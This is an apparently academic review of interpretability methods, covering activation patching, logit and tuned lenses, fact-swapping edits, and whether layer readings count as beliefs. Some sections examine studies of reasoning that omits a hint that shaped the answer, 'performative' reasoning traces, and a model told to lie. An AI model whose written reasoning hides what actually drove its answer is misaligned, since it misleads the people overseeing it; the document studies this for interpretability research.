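In the table, the decision token's recovery reaches 100% at layer 32, the last layer. This would happen with any model and any pair of prompts, because the answer depends only on the token's final vector. Recovery also starts at 0%, because the token's vector before the first layer is normally the same in both runs. A rise from 0% to 100% is therefore not a finding. Wang and colleagues treated the guaranteed 100% recovery as a finding when they patched Llama's last layer to test the effect of a user's opinion.

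The last-layer patch is still a good test of the code. Jiang (2026) warns in *Refit the Probe* that a researcher can easily save one tensor and overwrite a different one. In the software for Pythia models, for example, the last saved hidden state has already gone through the final normalisation, but the patch overwrites the state before normalisation. The program gives no error, but last-layer recovery would generally differ from 100%.

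The layer at which recovery rises shows when the effect reaches the decision token. If patching the decision token at layer 16 recovers 50% of the effect, attention brings in the other half after layer 16, from positions that still hold the changed wording. Recovery near zero in the early layers means only that the effect hasn't reached the decision token yet. *Semantic Gravity Wells* gives this explanation for its finding that patching any layer up to 17 had almost no effect on the forbidden word.

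Patching earlier positions shows where the effect is before it reaches the last prompt token. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) did this using, for each model, 16 pairs of equal-length requests that call for different software tools. It patched the outputs of attention and the multilayer perceptrons rather than whole hidden states. In the early layers, the effects appeared at the request tokens that differed. In later layers, the largest effects came from attention at the last prompt token.

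Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, found a similar move with whole hidden states in Gemma-3-4B-it, a model with 34 layers. Their first prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and their second replaced Dallas with Oakland. Copying the city token's state from the Oakland run into the Dallas run changed the answer at any layer up to 24 but no later, while copying the last token's state changed it only from layer 25 on. They call this point the handoff. It came at layer 22 in a prompt format that asked for a country's capital, so a handoff layer found with one prompt may not apply to another.

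Patching can change the answer even at a position where the two inputs are the same. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) patched vision transformers that count the objects in an image. Patching in the token of an additional object raised the count from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. Another object appeared in both images. Copying its middle-layer token from the one-object run into the two-object run lowered the count from 2 to 1, presumably because the token had by then picked up information about the rest of the image.

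### Misleading recoveries

A patch can seem to restore the base answer when it has only damaged the computation. Suppose the base gap is 1 and the changed gap is −3. A patch that damages the model so that both answers score equally brings the gap to 0, which counts as 75% recovery. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference to other measures but warn of this problem and advise checking each answer's score separately. This shows whether the base answer gained probability, as it should, or the other answer only lost it.

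*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) describes a version of the same mistake with four candidate answers. A patch that reduces the model to guessing produces the expected answer a quarter of the time, and comparing that rate with the unpatched run's gave Mazaheri six confident false positives. Mazaheri fixed this by comparing the expected answer's rate with the rates of the other wrong answers, since guessing raises them all equally. With only two options, a researcher can instead patch in the state from an unrelated question and measure how much of the effect that recovers.

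Recovery can also be negative for a harmless reason. In the tool-calling study, the last layer's multilayer perceptron lowers the score of whichever tool the model is about to name. Copying its output from the other run therefore lowers the score of the other run's tool, which already had the lower score, and widens the gap between the two tools.

The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Suppose a user's opinion reaches the answer through two attention heads, and either is enough to flip it. Restoring one head to its base output doesn't change the answer, because the other still carries the opinion. Copying one head's output from the changed run into the base run does flip the answer. If the flip needs both heads, restoring one undoes the flip, and copying one has no effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the first kind of patch tests what is sufficient to restore the base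 answer, and the second tests what is necessary to maintain it. Other heads may also compensate when a patch disrupts one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the measured effect was only about 30% of the real one.

Counting only restored answers hides partial effects, so the lack of any recovery in Qwen that Han and colleagues reported could conceal smaller shifts.

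Another approach is to delete the direction that a lens or probe reads and check whether the answer changes. Jiang shows that an unchanged answer proves little, because a model can store the same fact in two entries of its hidden state, and deleting one leaves the other. In Jiang's experiments, mostly on small models that track things like open brackets, a probe retrained after the deletion was as accurate as before (0.988 compared with 0.987 in one case). Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy after further deletions left no linear probe able to beat chance, but less than 3% after deletion of the same number of random directions.

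### Whether the model uses what the lens reads

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the directions that matter to the tuned lens also matter to the model. Their method, causal basis extraction, searches for the direction $v$ whose erasure changes the lens's output most. Erasing a direction means setting the hidden state's component along it to its average over the dataset. The influence of $v$ is

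$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h, v))\big)\right]$$

where $f$ is the lens and $r(h,v)$ is the hidden state after the erasure. The search then repeats among directions at right angles to those already found.

Belrose and colleagues next erased each direction inside the model, let the remaining layers run, and measured how much the final output changed. At layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M, directions with more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that had a large influence on the lens but only a small one on the model.

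A second test, stimulus-response alignment, checks whether changing a hidden state shifts the lens's output and the model's output in the same way. The researchers replaced the part of a hidden state that lies in the ten most influential directions with the corresponding part from another text. They compared the resulting change in the lens's log-probabilities with the change in the model's, using a cosine similarity that gives more weight to likely tokens. In Pythia 160M, the alignment was higher in later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

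These results are good evidence that the tuned lens isn't relying on features the model ignores. They are less informative about a particular pair of prompts, because both tests average over ordinary text and the difference between two wordings may lie outside the ten directions. The cosine also ignores size, so the alignment would still be perfect if every change in the lens were ten times as large as the model's. Alignment would increase somewhat with depth anyway, because the lens and the model give the same output at the final layer.

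The size of a lens disagreement is a poor guide to the size of its effect on the answer. In Mazaheri's experiments with the Jacobian lens, patching three different components moved the lens reading by amounts within 12% of one another, but the effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4. Part of this mismatch could come from Mazaheri's main score for the reading, a percentile rank that barely distinguishes a concept in first place from one in 25th.

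### Forcing an answer and swapping a fact

Zahedi and colleagues used the lenses to write to the hidden state as well as read it. One of their edits, the push, adds the direction of a word $w$ to the last token's state, where $\hat d_w$ is the direction with length 1:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \|h\|\,\hat d_w$$

The other edit, the swap, acts on the token that names a fact, such as "France". Write $a = h\cdot \hat d_o$ for how far the state extends along the old word $o$. The swap removes this component and adds a multiple $s$ of its size along the new word $n$:

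$$h_{\text{new}} = h - a\,\hat d_o + s\,|a|\,\hat d_n$$

The logit lens's direction for a word is $u_w$, the word's column of the unembedding matrix. The Jacobian lens's direction is $J_\ell^\top u_w$, the small change at layer $\ell$ that raises the word's score most on average. The table shows the first layer where a push worked on at least 90% of items. It also shows the success rates of a Jacobian-lens swap (with $s = 2$, at its best layer) and of copying the whole state from a prompt with the new word.

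| Task | Logit-lens push works from | J-lens push works from | J-lens swap | Copying the whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | layer 7 | layer 28 | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | layer 6 | layer 30 | 45% | 95% |
| Antonyms | layer 7 | layer 22 | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | layer 8 | layer 27 | 1% | 88% |

The logit lens is much better than the J-lens for forcing an answer, but much worse for swapping facts. At the layers where the J-lens swapped facts successfully in 73% and 45% of pairs, the logit lens succeeded in only 2% and 16%. Zahedi and colleagues explain that the logit-lens direction stays in the residual stream almost unchanged until the output, whereas later layers turn the J-lens direction into the word. The two edits also differ in size, which could explain part of the contrast. The push used to force an answer is as long as the hidden state itself,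 while a J-lens swap moves the state by only 1% to 5% of its length. The J-lens approximates the effect of small changes, so it may be unreliable for a push that large.

In a disagreement study, forcing "B" by adding its logit-lens direction at layer 7 is weak evidence. The added vector stays in the running sum, and the unembedding matrix turns it into a high score for "B", whether or not the layer-7 state normally favors either answer.

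J-lens swaps failed on antonyms and translations even though copying the whole state usually worked, so information about the word was present at that token but the J-lens didn't detect it. Zahedi and colleagues link these failures to words with many meanings, which an average over contexts represents badly. They suggest trying a swap only where the J-lens ranks the old word highly at its own token.

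The Dallas question shows why a lens reading needs a test. The J-lens ranked the state in its top five at the city token from layer 7 (the median over 25 questions about US cities), and also at the last token from layer 23. Replacing the state at the city token, for example Texas with California, produced the new state's capital in 92% of pairs. The same replacement at the last token produced it in at most 8%, and on the Dallas question the model answered "California". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model works out the capital from the state at the city token and doesn't use the copy at the last token.

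The failed swap is not conclusive on its own, because J-lens directions also work poorly at the last token in the push experiment. The copying experiment is stronger evidence, because replacing the last token's entire state at layers 23 and 24 didn't change the answer, even though "Texas" is already readable there. These results come from one model, though a pilot on a smaller Gemma showed the same contrast between pushes and swaps.

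### When the effect passes through written reasoning

If a model reasons before answering, a changed prompt can also affect the answer through the reasoning the model writes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, studied this with questions that contain a hint toward a right or wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". They were interested in cases where the written reasoning never mentions the hint.

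They applied the logit lens to the outputs of attention, rather than to the full hidden state, at positions in the reasoning where a word like "Stanford" or "professor" entered the top five. In Llama-3.2-3B, these words' scores peaked between layers 20 and 25. The words often appeared near "answer", after contrasts such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. This suggests attention was still retrieving the hint while the model wrote. Running the same search without a hint would show how often such words appear anyway.

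To measure the effect on the answer, they used causal mediation analysis, which separates the hint's direct effect from its effect through the reasoning. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint, and let $c$ and $c_h$ be the reasoning that the model writes for each. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the natural direct and indirect effects are

$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)], \qquad \text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)]$$

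Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with neither the hint nor the reasoning it produced, 0.25 with only the hint, 0.60 with only the reasoning, and 0.80 with both. The direct effect of the hint is 0.15, the indirect effect through the reasoning is 0.50, and the total effect is 0.70. The remaining 0.05 of the total is an interaction between the hint and the reasoning.

With the professor's hint, the indirect effect on the hinted answer was reliably above zero for all three smaller models and all three datasets. It was smaller than the direct effect for Gemma-3-4B on two datasets and larger for Llama-3-8B on two. When the prompt contained the answer in XML metadata, the direct effect was generally larger. In Qwen-3-32B, the metadata's indirect effect was negative, meaning the reasoning it prompted made the hinted answer less likely.

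Zaman and Srivastava argue that the reasoning is therefore not purely an after-the-fact justification. The evidence for this is weaker than the effect sizes suggest. Their test for unmentioned hints starts from cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, so if the mediation analysis used the same cases, the reasoning already led to that answer. Inserting that reasoning would raise the answer's probability even if the model had chosen the answer before writing a justification. They also used a language model to detect mentions of the hint, and it found only 31% of them, so some of the reasoning counted as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned the professor.

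The mediation analysis also doesn't test the lens reading, because it replaces the written reasoning, not the attention outputs at layers 20 to 25. To test whether those outputs matter, a researcher would have to patch in their values from a run without the hint while keeping the text fixed.

### Four possible results

For a given layer and position, a lens comparison and a patch can give four combinations.

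| Lens disagreement | Patch moves the answer | What a researcher can say |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Yes | The two states decode differently, and the answer depends on something that differs between them. |
| Present | No | The difference is readable here, but there is no sign that the answer depends on this copy of it. |
| Absent | Yes | The state carries a difference that affects the answer, in a form this lens doesn't show. |
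| Absent | No | There is no evidence that the effect has reached this layer and position. |

Patching replaces the whole vector, so the decoded difference may not be the cause even when both tests are positive. A narrower patch changes only the component along the option direction. In the worked example, the lens decodes almost no shift in the gap at layer 16, so patching that component alone would have little direct effect. Most of the 50% recovery there must come from other parts of the state.

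Zahedi and colleagues found a disagreement at the last token of the Dallas question, at layers 23 and 24, that had no effect on the answer. The state's name did affect the answer, but through the city token. A researcher who had patched only the last token at these layers might have concluded that the model doesn't use the name at all.

In the same experiments, swapping the state at the city token at layer 21 changed most answers, even though the state didn't enter the logit lens's top five there until layer 22. A flat logit-lens curve could therefore miss a difference that affects the model's answer.

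If neither test finds an effect, the effect may be at another position, or the dataset may be too small. A claim that there is no effect needs an equivalence test on the recovery, and the claim applies only to the prompts, layer and position tested. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching can detect only components that handle the difference between the two prompts, so a component that does the same work under both wordings will appear irrelevant even if the model couldn't answer without it.

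## Whether a layer's decoded answer is a belief

Suppose a lens decodes "A" at layer 24 under one wording and "B" under another, and patching shows that the answer depends on that layer. Saying that the model believed A in the first run and B in the second could mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

People who say a layer believes "A" may mean only that a lens can decode that answer from its hidden state. The evidence for this is that "A" outranks the other options more often on questions where A is the model's eventual answer than on other questions. A layer that puts "A" first for every question fails this test, which is why the swapped-label control matters here too.

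Someone who says the model believes "A" at a given layer may mean that it would answer "A" if it skipped the remaining layers. For the logit lens this is almost true by definition, because the lens is the model with those layers removed. But the model would answer "A" only if "A" were the top token in the whole vocabulary, not just ahead of "B". In the worked example, the option gap at layer 8 favours "A" but the top token is "the", so the shortened model would write "the". With a tuned or Jacobian lens, the answer comes from the shortened model plus a map that isn't part of the model. To show that a shortened model answers competently, a researcher has to run it on many questions and compare its answers with the full model's.

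A layer's decoded answer may differ from what the model believes is true, because the lens ranks possible next words. For example, when Huan and colleagues told Llama to lie about Australia's capital, it settled on "Melbourne". Skipping the last layer or two might well have produced the same answer, but that would be no reason to think the model represents Melbourne as the capital.

### The betting argument

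Belrose and colleagues argue that the sequence of logit-lens readings can't be a rational agent's changing beliefs. Their argument starts from a rule about rational belief. Someone who expects to be 50% confident of rain by tonight should be 50% confident already. Beliefs may change, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the change from the belief itself:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_{\text{later}} \mid p_{\text{now}}\,] = p_{\text{now}}$$

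Logit-lens readings break this rule because the lens is biased against some tokens until the last layers. Suppose that at layer 10 it gives a certain token an average probability of 0.01, while the final output gives it 0.05. If the lens's probability is the price of a ticket that pays $1 when that token comes next, the ticket costs 1 cent on average. It is worth 5 cents on average if the final output matches how often the token occurs. Someone who buys a ticket at each of 1,000 positions can then expect to gain $40, and the expected profit grows with more text. The argument uses the lens's probabilities only as prices, so the model doesn't have to accept bets or care about money.

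This is a good reason not to treat the logit lens's probabilities as those of a rational agent. It settles less about the model itself, partly because Belrose and colleagues measure bias by comparing average probabilities, and a lens can match those averages while its errors remain predictable. Suppose the lens gives "A" a probability of 0.9 on half of a set of questions and 0.1 on the other half, while the final output gives 0.6 and 0.4. Both averages are 0.5, so the lens counts as unbiased, even though every reading of 0.9 drops to 0.6 in the final output. A stricter test would group the readings by value and compare each group's average with the final output. The published bias figures also come from ordinary text, so they don't show how the lens errs between "A" and "B" at a decision token.

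The other difficulty is that a tuned lens removes most of the bias, and its training explains why. Suppose a lens could add a separate constant $c_v$ to the logit of each token $v$. With $p$ for the final output and $q$ for the lens's distribution, the training loss would change with that constant at the rate

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial c_v}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\big] = \mathbb{E}[q(v)] - \mathbb{E}[p(v)]$$

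At the minimum this is zero, so the two averages match for every token, as the test for bias requires. The real tuned lens has fewer adjustable constants than there are tokens, so the match is only approximate. Even a layer that held no information about the text would pass the test, so passing is not evidence of belief. The logit lens's failure is not evidence against belief either, because the hidden state is the same in both cases and only the decoder has changed.

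It is also debatable whether the rule should apply between layers. It usually covers changes in response to new evidence, but later layers receive no new text and continue a calculation on the same text. There are, however, betting arguments for reasoners who are still computing, and Belrose and colleagues cite one. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a language model's beliefs must change over time in any particular way. They regard such rules as more disputed than rules about beliefs held at one time. They discuss changes during training or in response to text, but not changes from one layer to the next.

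### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein reject the argument that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next token. A system's training goal doesn't determine how the system achieves it. For example, evolution favoured humans who reproduced, and humans came to track the truth about many things as a by-product. Herrmann and Levinstein ask what a representation inside a model would need for "belief" to be a useful word for it, without claiming that models have beliefs. They propose four standards that a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

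Accuracy requires the decoded answers to be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. In a two-prompt study, the researcher has to check this at the layer being studied and under both wordings. Moral dilemmas have no known answers, so a framing study that uses them would have to run the check on factual questions in the same format.

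High accuracy isn't enough to show that a decoded answer is a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes from another study that scored above 80% on common facts, and found that accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the statements included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had picked up something that merely coincided with truth in the original data. The lens has a similar problem on exam questions, where the label the model is about to write is usually also the label of the answer it would regard as true. A lens that reads only the upcoming label will therefore seem to read what the model regards as true. Instructing the model to lie makes the two labels differ, so it becomes possible to tell which one the lens reads.

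Coherence requires beliefs to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. Disagreement between equivalent prompts is evidence against coherence, which makes it hard to describe a disagreement curve in terms of belief. At layer 24 of the worked example, the lens gives "A" a probability of 0.858 under the base prompt and 0.646 under the changed one, counting only the two options. If the prompts are equivalent and these probabilities are used as prices for a ticket that pays $1 if "A" is right, someone could buy the ticket for 65 cents, sell it for 86 cents and gain 21 cents whichever answer is right. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. At the last layer the gain would be 52 cents, and the lens can't be the cause because the probabilities there are the model's own. The larger the disagreement, the weaker the case for saying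 that the model believes A in one run and B in the other. It would be more accurate to say that the lens output shows no stable view of the question.

A changed answer shows incoherence only if the two prompts are equivalent. A user's opinion is evidence of a sort, and a rational agent might give it some weight. Flips under a plain paraphrase are better evidence of incoherence, as are cases where a model answers "A" in both option orders and so gives incompatible answers. In Hwang and colleagues' tests on the smaller models, the flip rate under paraphrase ranged from 11% to 23%. Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect perfect coherence from models or people, so a few such failures wouldn't rule out belief.

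Agreement between two prompts is weak evidence for belief, since a constant bias towards answering "A" also produces it. Softmax guarantees that the options' probabilities sum to 1, so that sum also means little. A more demanding test is to ask in one prompt whether a statement is true and in another whether it is false, then check that the two probabilities of "yes" add up to about 1. Herrmann and Levinstein also want the same method to work on combined statements such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

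Uniformity requires one representation, decoded in one way, to work across subjects. The logit lens applies the same unembedding matrix to every question, but the direction that separates "A" from "B" has no fixed content. It may separate Paris from Rome in one question and censoring a post from leaving it up in the next, and swapping the options reverses its meaning. Herrmann and Levinstein count a direction that flips with the subject as a different way of decoding. One could reply that the rule "read the label, then look up what it stands for" is the same everywhere. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for more elaborate decoding methods, so the reply has some force, but it makes the prompt part of the decoder. Even probes built to find truth may fail this standard. In one study they cite, the direction for truth differed between positively and negatively worded statements about cities.

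Use requires the model to draw on the representation as one draws on a belief. Patching supplies part of the evidence, but a changed answer letter is a poor test because pushing a hidden state towards "A" raises the score of "A" almost mechanically. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that recommends an umbrella for a rainy day. If an intervention made the model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should recommend something worse, such as a newspaper, even though the intervention didn't directly change the recommendation. Zahedi and colleagues came closer to this kind of test when they replaced one US state with another at the city token and the model named the new state's capital.

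### Evidence that a layer commits to an answer

A layer's decoded answer is most plausibly a belief when the model seems to reach that answer at one layer and keep it in later layers. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, looked for such a layer in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets. They used the logit lens to rank the four answer labels at every layer, and tracked the rank of the model's final answer. They define the hard decision layer as the one where this label's average rank improves most.

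Every such curve has a steepest step, so every model has a hard decision layer by definition. The size of that step is more informative. In Qwen3 4B, on QASC questions that require combining several facts, the eventual answer's average rank improved from 2.31 to 1.04 at layer 25 of 36. Random ordering would give an average of 2.5, and an average of 1 means the eventual answer already leads on every question. The table shows the accuracy of the lens's top option.

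| Model and dataset | Before the hard decision layer | At the hard decision layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, QASC | 31% | 70% | 72% |
| Qwen3 4B, CommonsenseQA | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QASC | 28% | 59% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 25% | 45% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SuperGPQA | 29% | 41% | 32% |

(The paper's captions differ on whether the middle column covers that layer alone or averages it with later ones.)

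Qwen fits the description of a model whose answer is fixed at one layer, but Llama doesn't. Llama's accuracy rose another 14 to 17 percentage points after its hard decision layer on three of the datasets, so its leading option must have changed on at least that share of the questions. On MMLU-Pro, the eventual answer had an average rank of 1.97 at that layer, which is not much better than random. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that Llama could drop up to 43.75% of its layers and remain competitive, but by their own figures this would lower its accuracy by those same 14 to 17 points.

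It is also unclear whether Qwen selects an answer at layer 25 or only a label. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal replaced the letter labels with Roman numerals, accuracy at layer 25 fell from 70% to 57%, although final accuracy rose from 72% to 77%. The questions were the same, so the reading at layer 25 must depend on more than whether the model has computed the answer. The model may encode the answer in another form and need more layers to attach an unusual label to it. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that their method would miss an answer encoded as "b" or "second", so chance-level readings before layer 25 don't show that the answer was still undetermined.

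If a model has committed to an answer by the hard decision layer, its final answers to two prompts should nearly always differ when the runs favour different options at that layer, and seldom differ when they favour the same one. This is easy to check with saved readings. Qwen would probably pass the test, and Llama would often fail it. Passing would show only that the choice of label is stable over the remaining layers, and the model could still be lying or guessing.

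### Lens readings as a measure of belief during reasoning

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, use lens readings to follow a model's answer while it writes out its reasoning. At the end of each reasoning step, they read the probability of the correct answer's token and count the model as committed if that probability exceeds 0.3. They compare this with whether the text has stated the answer yet. The two measures matched on 61.9% of steps on average across nine models and seven benchmarks. Most mismatches came after the lens reading had settled, while the model was still writing.

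Li and colleagues checked the lens against Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into a separate prompt and has the model describe it. Across 8,864 steps, the two methods agreed 75.6% of the time at middle layers. Only Patchscopes found the answer in the other 24.4%, and only the lens found it in 0.0%. They conclude that the lens is a "conservative estimator", meaning it may miss a commitment but rarely shows a false one.

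These figures don't establish that, because they would be the same if the lens never found the answer at middle layers and Patchscopes found it on 24.4% of steps. The lens alone would then find the answer on 0.0% of steps, and the two methods would agree on the other 75.6%, since neither would have found it. This is plausible because Li and colleagues also report that the answer's probability often rises sharply only near the last layers. The figures don't include how often both methods found the answer.

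The comparison with a tuned lens has the same weakness. Agreement was at least 99.2% in four combinations of model and benchmark, but two methods that each find the answer on 0.4% of steps will agree at least 99.2% of the time even if they never pick the same step. Li and colleagues also trained their tuned lens on only 30 problems. If it started out identical to the logit lens, as Belrose and colleagues' version does, the training may not have changed it much.

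Li and colleagues also claim that their figures for how well the text matches the model's commitment are lower bounds. This doesn't follow even if the lens is conservative, because missing a commitment can make the match look better than it is. For example, if the text states the answer only at the last of ten steps, and the lens also finds it only there, the measured match is 100%. But if the model had settled on the answer at step 5, the true match would be 50%, because steps 5 to 9 would be mismatches.

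Li and colleagues' measure also tracks only the correct answer, so a model that assigns high probability to a wrong one looks uncommitted. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss Harding's requirement that a representation be capable of being wrong. A reading that can register only true beliefs doesn't meet it. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the model derives the number 16 in one step and writes "Therefore, the minimum value is 16" in the next, but the probability of the correct answer jumps from 0 to 1 only at the second step. They accept that the lens may be detecting commitment to a token rather than knowledge of the solution.

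The researchers' best evidence for a belief-like state comes from changing the text. In 1,733 cases where the lens reading had settled, they replaced the words of one such step with words from another problem's solution. Final accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 2.0 when they replaced a nearby step. The reading seems to pick out points after which the text matters less, as we would expect if the model had already reached its answer. The difference is small, though, and on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, the same replacement lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

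A test on the hidden states is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues subtracted the answer token's direction at four strengths and reported the strength with the largest effect. At strength 1, the subtraction removes the component along that direction, but at strength 10 it leaves a component nine times as large pointing the opposite way. In the most affected setting, 11 of 20 answers switched between right and wrong. Some outputs at high strengths became repeated word fragments, so damage to the computation may explain some of the switches.

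*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) uses lens readings to guide training. In the kind of reinforcement learning it studies, a model writes a solution, goes back to some point in it and writes alternative continuations, and the training rewards the steps that lead to correct answers. Going back is useful only where the outcome is still open. To find such points, one version of the method stops at line breaks and adds "So the final answer is". It then records the log-probability that each layer gives to the answer the solution eventually reached. If $b_t$ is the list of these values at line break $t$, the score for the passage in between is

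$$s = \|b_t - b_{t-1}\|_2$$

This amounts to a logit-lens disagreement between two prompts. The base prompt is part of a solution, and the changed prompt adds one more passage to it. This method also avoids a fault in Li and colleagues' measure, because it tracks the model's own answer whether or not that answer is right.

The method seems to work. Before training, the best signal for locating changes in the estimated chance of success was of this general kind in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. The study had three such signals, including the lens profile, so this result doesn't show that the lens profile was best in all eight. In training, the best signal raised the average mathematics score of one 7-billion-parameter model by 2.6 points over the strongest alternative. The method can work even if the readings aren't beliefs. The reward comes from checking the answers, so a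 misleading reading wastes a continuation but can't corrupt the training, as *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* points out.

### Forced answers and trained probes

A researcher can also interrupt a model's reasoning and ask for its answer, which uses every layer and needs no lens. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this at many points in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). It compared the forced answers with two other predictions of the model's eventual answer, one from probes trained on the hidden states and one from a second language model that read only the text so far and could decline to guess.

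On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probes and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates, at least for DeepSeek-R1. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the text reader's. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond. Part of the difference on MMLU arises because a probe that is accurate from the start has little room to improve.

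A forced answer shows what the model would output now, but the model may work out that answer only when prompted for it, since the added prompt gives it a few more steps of computation. A probe reads states that already exist, but it is trained to predict the model's final answer, so it may predict that answer before the model has reached it. When the two methods agree, both of these possibilities become less likely. Boppana and colleagues also used the probes' confidence to stop the reasoning early, which saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy.

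Ordinary linear probes, which read a single position, performed near chance. The successful probes used attention to combine many positions. Lens studies of written reasoning could have the same problem as the linear probes, because the logit lens also reads one vector at a time and, apart from the normalisation, reads it linearly. At an arbitrary point in a long solution, the answer may not be at the position being decoded. The decision token is a better place to look, since the model has to move the answer there to write it.

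Forced answers show whether the answer flips between two prompts, but not at which layer the runs separate. A probe can be trained at every layer and, unlike the lens, can test whether a layer encodes the answer the same way under both wordings. The researcher trains the probe on the base prompts only, then applies it to the changed prompts. If it still predicts the model's answers, including those that flipped, the encoding is the same. If it fails only on the changed prompts, the new wording may have altered the encoding, so a lens difference at that layer doesn't necessarily mean that the answer has changed.
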